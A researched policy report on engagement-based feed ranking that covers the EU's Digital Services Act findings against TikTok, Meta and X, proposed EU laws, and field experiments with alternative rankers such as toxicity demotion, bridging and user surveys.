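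Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American in that group, died by suicide in February 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him. A control group is normally the best way to learn whether a safeguard works, and this one gave TikTok a far more relevant comparison than a count of deleted videos. But it also left children without protection against a danger the company had already identified.

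The Commission says that dispersion doesn't reduce repetition enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. It blames the button's weakness on viewing time, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). In the invented example above, if pressing "not interested" took 10 points off the video about loneliness, its score would fall from 20.2 to 10.2. It would still rank above the comedy sketch, which scores 9, because the user's expected viewing time counts for more than the button press.

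TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform works. It says it gives users "direct and intuitive control". It has not explained publicly which statements it considers wrong.

### Ranking without viewing time

Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that regulators want TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, make its controls easier to use, test the algorithm regularly and stop relying on viewing time. Removing viewing time would take the largest term out of the example. The comedy sketch would then score 1 and the video about loneliness 0.2, reversing their order.

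Such a rule would be easy to state and fairly easy to check. The New Mexico judge rejected requests to change Meta's algorithms partly because the requests were too vague to enforce, and that objection would not apply here.

However, if TikTok dropped viewing time and simply relied more on likes, the feed could become less responsive to most users and no healthier. Likes and comments are also engagement, and they come disproportionately from people who react a lot, such as those at the political extremes in the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues. Viewing time also includes the majority who rarely react. The effect of dropping it therefore depends largely on how TikTok would collect explicit preferences, and from how many people.

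### What remains before a decision

TikTok can now examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can then accept binding commitments, as it did over TikTok's advertising records in December 2025, or rule that TikTok has broken the law. If it rules against TikTok, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

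Reuters' *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that ByteDance could face such a fine in 2027. ByteDance doesn't publish its revenue, but Stokel-Walker cites a report that the company hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion. The Commission has issued only one fine under the act so far, €120 million against X, which it announced 17 months after its preliminary findings. At the same pace, the decision on TikTok's rabbit holes would come in spring 2028, and the company could then go to court.

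Dittmer sees this slowness as the act's main weakness. Platforms write their own risk reports. Regulators must then prove that the reports or the safeguards fall short, but they have no clear standards to measure them against. The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach even a preliminary view of TikTok's rabbit holes.

### Meta and X

The Commission made a similar accusation of addictive design against Facebook and Instagram on 10 July 2026. It said Meta ignored information about how long minors use the apps at night and relied on time limits that teenagers can easily dismiss (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

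The last phrase is much vaguer than the later demand about viewing time. Meta could cut the weight on comments by a tenth and claim to have complied. *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls the legal basis of the finding "contestable" and describes the decision as largely strategic and symbolic. The criticism has merit, since none of the act's articles requires a platform to switch off infinite scroll. But the act's preamble mentions designs that may encourage behavioural addiction, and legislators chose broad duties so that the law wouldn't go out of date with each new feature.

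Meta has the same right to reply as TikTok, and the same 6% limit applies. In a separate investigation, the Commission is still examining rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. Its latest finding against Meta, on 3 December, was about scam advertisements rather than the order of the feed.

Action on X's ranking has been even slower. The €120 million fine X received in December 2025 was for its misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising records and its refusal to give researchers public data, not for its feed (Law Society of Ireland, *X’s €120 million fine a first under DSA*, 2025). X appealed to the EU's General Court (The Record, *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*), but it also drew up a plan to comply, which the Commission approved in July 2026 (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

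The Commission has been examining X's recommender since December 2023. It extended the inquiry in January 2026, and PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the inquiry now covers the switch to a ranking system based on Grok. The Commission is not known to have reached a preliminary finding on the ranking.

On the same day, the Commission opened a separate case about the Grok chatbot, which people had used to make sexual images of real women and children (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That case was still undecided in early December. It matters to feeds because it tests the same duty to assess risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. One report classed the spread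 of child abuse images as a "low risk item". A platform that can leave a chatbot out of its risk reports can presumably also leave out an inconvenient effect of its ranking.

### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

The Commission has proposed two further laws, which need the approval of the European Parliament and national governments. It proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, five days after the rabbit-hole finding. A review it published in 2024 had concluded that existing consumer law dealt poorly with addictive design and other unfair online practices, and estimated that these practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year.

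Isola, writing two days before the proposal, expected it to require businesses to give consumers effective controls for turning off features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. That would be a more definite duty than assessing a risk, and consumer law can also cover companies too small for Articles 34 and 35. But a control that users must find and switch on is weaker than the defaults the Commission wants from Meta. Such controls would also affect how the feed plays and scrolls more than which videos it recommends.

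Martin reports that the EU KIDS Act, proposed in September, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, and that officials said the TikTok investigation had inspired this rule.

CCIA Europe, a trade group for technology companies, argued during the Commission's 2025 consultation on the Digital Fairness Act that Europe should enforce its existing rules better before adding new ones. Vergnolle, who has no sympathy for the platforms, similarly asks whether vigorous enforcement of existing law would achieve more than Europe's new ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. The TikTok case gives this argument some support, because the Commission found a way to challenge engagement ranking under an act that doesn't mention it.

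Dittmer wants the new laws to go further. She argues for binding design standards, a requirement that companies prove their products are safe, and feeds built on preferences users express rather than on profiling. She also criticises governments that are turning to social media bans for teenagers, which leave the feed unchanged for everyone else.

The KIDS Act could fall short of her standard because of the word "solely". Facebook already surveys users and lets their answers influence its weights, so it could say it doesn't rely on engagement alone. TikTok could make the same claim by adding an occasional question and giving the answers 1% of the score. To prevent this, the final law would need to set a minimum weight for children's stated preferences, or require tests of what the feed shows them.

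## Experiments in ranking for something other than engagement

If TikTok stops relying on viewing time, as European regulators want, it will need something else to rank by. Researchers have tested several alternatives on real feeds since 2022. The broadest test, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 presidential election. The changes slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties and had mixed effects on time spent on the platforms, but participants reported slightly worse experiences.

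### Re-ordering a feed without the platform's help

Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose better rankings, and a panel of academics judged the entries. Three of the five rankings the team tested came from this contest. It chose the other two itself and built them on software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for them.

Participants installed a browser extension on their computers. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, explains that the extension captures the feed, changes it and displays the result. When a participant in the Challenge opened X, for example, the extension intercepted the first 50 posts before they appeared and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server scored the posts and re-ordered them, removed some or added others, leaving advertisements where they were. The control group's posts were also sent to the server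 but came back unchanged after the same half-second delay, so slower loading can't explain the results.

| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarisation index, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage | −0.042 (significant) |
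| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat | −0.020 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Added stories matched to the user's interests from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 (significant) |

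The names of the first two rankers are a little misleading. Bridging usually means favouring posts approved of by people who usually disagree, but these rankers scored only the wording of a post. The second used this formula:

score = constructive qualities − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Each term is an average of several scores between 0 and 1. Suppose two posts about hospital closures both score 0.5 for constructive qualities. One is a nurse's calm account, which scores 0.1 for divisive rhetoric and 0.1 for toxicity. The other is well argued but furious, and scores 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity. Uprank Bridging would score them equally, while the second ranker would give the calm post 0.4 and the furious one 0.

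### Less hostility, but a slightly worse experience

Stray and colleagues measured affective polarisation with an index of how warmly people felt towards each party's voters and how comfortable they were having friends from each side. Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by about 1.5.

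Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. Participants' knowledge of the news did not measurably improve, even with the ranker that added news.

The survey also asked whether people had recently learned something useful on each platform, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. An index of these answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. In Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests that seeing more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", and notes that the team had little chance to test the rankers on users first. The ranker that moved toxic posts down reduced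 polarisation without a significant worsening of the index, which makes it the most promising of the five.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 on Reddit (about 11%), and rose by 0.32 on X (about 11%). The changes are small in minutes because participants used the sites so little on their computers.

The paper's title refers to reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. He speculates that X's ranking had favoured infuriating posts so heavily that users found a milder feed a relief. Stray says the team doesn't know why X differed.

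The time figures also seem to describe only two of the rankers, because they match the results for the two Jigsaw-based rankers to within a thousandth of a minute. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a rise on X of only 0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval cut time there by half a minute a day. It is therefore plausible that some rankers can make the feed on X less divisive and still hold people's attention, but this is not a general result.

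### How far to trust a small effect

Polarisation on the feeling thermometer has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree fall to reversing two and a half years of that rise. But the thermometer result alone did not meet the usual standard for significance; only the combined index did. The fall in the index equals about 1.3 years of the long-run rise of 0.021 standard deviations a year.

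An effect this small doesn't contradict Meta's null results from 2020, because those experiments could easily have missed it. The effect is also about as large as the estimated effect of leaving Facebook or Instagram for five weeks that year.

The result could still be partly luck. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and chance alone would produce a change in polarisation this large about one time in 40. A strict correction for ten outcomes would require a change so large that chance would produce it only one time in 200. The researchers had planned from the start to pool the five rankers, since each had only about 1,400 people. Pooling made a small effect easier to detect, but it averaged very different designs. The sample was too small to show that any one ranker worked better than another.

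Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. People left every group at similar rates, so dropout probably didn't cause the effect. However, the researchers had to screen more than 250,000 people to find their sample, and 62% of those in it were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The people who volunteered and stayed may differ from ordinary users.

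The extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. This is one reason Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. They also argue that less polarised users would share less polarising material with their friends, and that politicians and journalists would change what they post to suit the new ranking.

That argument has some support because publishers and parties told Facebook they had adapted to its 2018 formula. But adaptation could also weaken the effect. Creators might learn to add a touching personal story to an attack because the software rewards personal stories. Any harm to users' experience could also grow along with the benefits. No platform is known to have run the test.

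### Moving hostile posts, or hiding them

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a shorter experiment on X that isolated the effect of hostile political posts. Its participants were 1,256 Americans recruited during the 2024 campaign. After three days of normal use, a browser extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

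For one group, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91%. This group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than its control group. Another group saw 23% more flagged posts and felt 2.5 degrees colder. Either effect alone could be close to zero, but opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the feed caused the change. Piccardi and colleagues, who published the final version in *Science* in November 2025, found no detectable difference in the effects between supporters of the two parties.

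The 2.1 degrees isn't directly comparable with the Challenge's 1.5, because it measures warmth towards opponents rather than the gap between the two sides. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the study helps explain the earlier null results. He thinks changing how many posts people see from each side does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. He and another expert, Daniel Gayo Avello, caution that the study was short and took place during a heated campaign. It also covered only people who used X in a web browser.

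The early version found no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published paper found that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

An earlier experiment found a clearer drop in engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), an account by one of the researchers, explains that the extension hid anything that software predicted at least two in ten people would find rude or disrespectful. The 742 participants' engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three sites, and their time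 on Facebook fell by about 9%. They spent some of the time they saved on other platforms, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic.

The loss of engagement doesn't show that people missed the toxic posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, more toxic posts made participants 18% more likely to open the comments, but some of these posts left them worse off, judging by how much they wanted to be paid to read more. As with the potato chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people consumed more of something they didn't necessarily value. The team has since registered a trial, *Perception of browser extension* (2026), to check whether the extension's delay affects users' experience, and will adjust its estimates if it does.

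*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment, also links less toxicity to less use. People shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts overall, and to a lesser extent because they became less willing to share toxic ones.

The trade-off isn't universal, though. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. Filters reduced how much offensive material people saw without changing their behaviour, so Nextdoor lost nothing measurable, but it also didn't get the livelier and more civil conversation that platforms often promise from such filters.

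A team led by William Brady used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds, to assign 2,000 Americans to one of three rankings for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranking demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that users of this feed saw less outrage than users of an engagement-based feed and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, so the same feed might work differently elsewhere.

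### Surveys and quality scores

Platforms already use some signals besides engagement. The best public account is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Staff from five of the seven said their platforms used surveys about individual posts.

A platform first shows a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" beside a small random sample of posts. It then trains a model on the answers, so that it can predict what any user would say about any post. Finally, it adds the prediction to the ranking score with a weight of its own:

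ranking score = predicted engagement terms + *w* × P("worth my time")

Surveying a random sample of users captures the views of people who rarely like or comment, but models predict the survey answers poorly. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means that its model explained only about 4% of the variation in the answers.

Survey answers also depend on wording. For example, people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Would this post make people angry?". On five-point scales they mostly choose four or five, so YouTube once offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Even so, when Facebook added a "worth your time" prediction to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

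A quality score rates the post itself and doesn't depend on the viewer. Paid raters may assign it, or software trained on their judgements, or a simple rule such as one that penalises pages full of advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which such scores looked bad for business at first and good later:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and was above the comparison group's after three months |
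| Facebook removed some quality scores for a test group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |

Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, so they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases. The two cases suggest that some of the apparent conflict between quality and profit comes from the length of the test. They don't show how often a short test would lead to the wrong conclusion, and both come from the companies' own records.

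Broader effects are harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook switched to its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with the stated aim of improving well-being. When it surveyed 100,000 people about the change, it found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months.

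### Bridging and Community Notes

Community Notes on X is the best-known working example of bridging, although it ranks notes rather than posts. Volunteers write notes that correct a post or add context to it, and others rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

The software doesn't ask anyone's politics. It looks for the main division in how people have rated past notes, and gives each rater a position on it. It then explains each rating roughly as follows:

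rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If one side loves a note and the other rejects it, the last term absorbs the difference. Only support from across the divide raises the note's own helpfulness score, which must pass a threshold. Suppose that 80 raters lean left and 20 lean right:

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Simple vote | Helpfulness, viewpoint removed |
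|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74 of 100 | About 50% |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70 of 100 | About 70% |

Note A wins a simple vote because the left has more raters, but note B wins under bridging. Bridging makes it harder for a campaign by one side to push a note through. But an accurate note may stay hidden if one side refuses to accept it, which is most likely on the most divisive subjects.

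According to Cunningham and colleagues, Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that notes chosen this way scored better for both helpfulness and correcting false information. A 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments that drew reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality.

The evidence for bridging in a whole feed is weaker. Stafford counts the Prosocial Ranking Challenge as another success for the method behind Community Notes, but the successful ranker he means scored posts by their wording, not by who approved of them. The Diverse Approval ranker was the most similar to Community Notes and had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. It used a language model to guess what each party would value, and the team had not systematically checked those guesses, so real ratings might work better.

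Bridging may also mislead people about public opinion. In experiments with simulated feeds, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that a bridging algorithm reduced moralised political posts but led participants to underestimate how common some of them were.

### Controls that few people use

Another option is to let users decide, with buttons such as "see less like this" or a choice between feeds. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of people use such controls, apart from following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1 and 10% of users opted out of its ranked feed.

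Changing a default has far more effect than offering a setting people must switch on. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to switch the setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. People who never change a setting may therefore be content with it, or may not have thought about it.

The few people who use controls can still improve the feed for others. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on clicks of the small "X" that dismisses a post, and used it to predict which posts people would dislike. More users then said posts were worth their time, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%. But organised groups can use the same buttons to bury posts they oppose, so platforms limit how much each person's clicks count.

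### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) turn much of this evidence into proposals for legislators and companies in *Better Feeds*. They wrote it for a working group that included Arvind Narayanan and Jonathan Stray at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. The group calls today's feeds versus chronological ones a false choice, because chronological feeds reward people who post constantly.

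It would require platforms to publish their ranking weights, their measures of long-term value to users and the metrics they use to judge their product teams. Every platform would have to offer at least one feed designed for long-term value. Minors would get such a feed by default, or one without personalisation if the platform didn't know enough about what benefits them.

Under the most specific proposal, platforms would continuously keep some users off design changes for at least 12 months (a holdout), publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. Outside the United States, where the group thinks the law allows more, platforms would also have to measure and report harm to people at particular risk. This would help reveal harm that doesn't show up in an average.

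A regulator could easily check whether a company had run a year-long holdout. The test would have caught the YouTube reversal, which appeared within three months. It might have missed the Facebook reversal, because the only later figure comes from two years after the change. It would also mostly miss the effects of changes in what creators post. Because it compares this year's feed with last year's, it would not detect harm common to both. "Long-term value" is even vaguer. A judge might object to it much as the New Mexico judge objected to the state's requests about Meta's algorithms, unless the law specified who defines it and how.

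### Why platforms have not switched

Platforms have adopted the parts of these designs that help them keep users. They have been slower to adopt goals such as reducing hostility, which benefit society more than the platforms.

Revenue is the most obvious reason platforms keep ranking for engagement. Experiments with mostly chronological feeds in 2020 cut time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and hiding toxic posts reduced the number of advertisements users viewed. Stray criticises pure engagement ranking but argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement* that someone who returns to a product for years is probably getting something out of it.

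Companies might also end a test before a better design shows its benefits. The researchers Luke Thorburn and Aviv Ovadya wrote in Nieman Lab in 2023 that engagement sometimes drops after a well-meant change and then slowly recovers, but that companies tend to "get cold feet" and cancel the test before the recovery.

Competition makes the risk greater. When the toxicity experiment made Facebook less engaging, users spent some of the lost time on rival platforms. A company that acts alone may therefore lose users, and society may gain less than expected because those users see toxic posts elsewhere. A rule that applied to every platform would reduce this problem.

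### Whose values the ranking would serve

Even a company willing to lose money would have to decide what counts as a good post. Critics object that every alternative to engagement is also an editorial choice, and the rankers in the Challenge involved many such choices. Add News drew a quarter of its stories from the left, half from the centre and a quarter from the right. It chose outlets partly by their Ad Fontes Media ratings, which often differ from AllSides' ratings for left-wing outlets. Challenging Stereotypes excluded strongly partisan posts. The ranker that demoted moral outrage would demote some anger at corruption or police violence along with abuse.

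The new measures are also proxies, and they can fail in the same way engagement does. Stray and colleagues had to drop a "nuance" score because it mostly measured comment length. They also dropped a profanity score because it flagged too many constructive posts.

The usual reply is that ranking by engagement or by newest-first is an editorial choice too. Facebook decided that a significant comment was worth 30 likes, and nobody voted on that. This shows that today's feeds aren't neutral, but it doesn't settle who should choose how they rank posts. Deliberately changing how voters feel about the other party is a more troubling use of power than ranking for clicks, even if the company's aim is good. Piccardi and colleagues showed that the same tool can make people feel colder towards the other party as easily as warmer. Participants in both experiments had agreed to take part, whereas a platform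 could make either change without telling anyone.

A law requiring feeds to favour compassion might be harder to defend under the First Amendment than a law restricting engagement ranking. The federal judge in the California case doubted that a feed that only predicts clicks expresses a message, but a feed that favours compassion expresses one much more clearly.

One way to avoid imposing a single set of values is to let people choose among rankings made by different groups. Members of the Challenge team are building open-source software called GreenEarth, which will let users of Bluesky and related apps pick or create such feeds. But if these users resemble those on other platforms, most will keep the feed they are given, so somebody will still have to choose the default.
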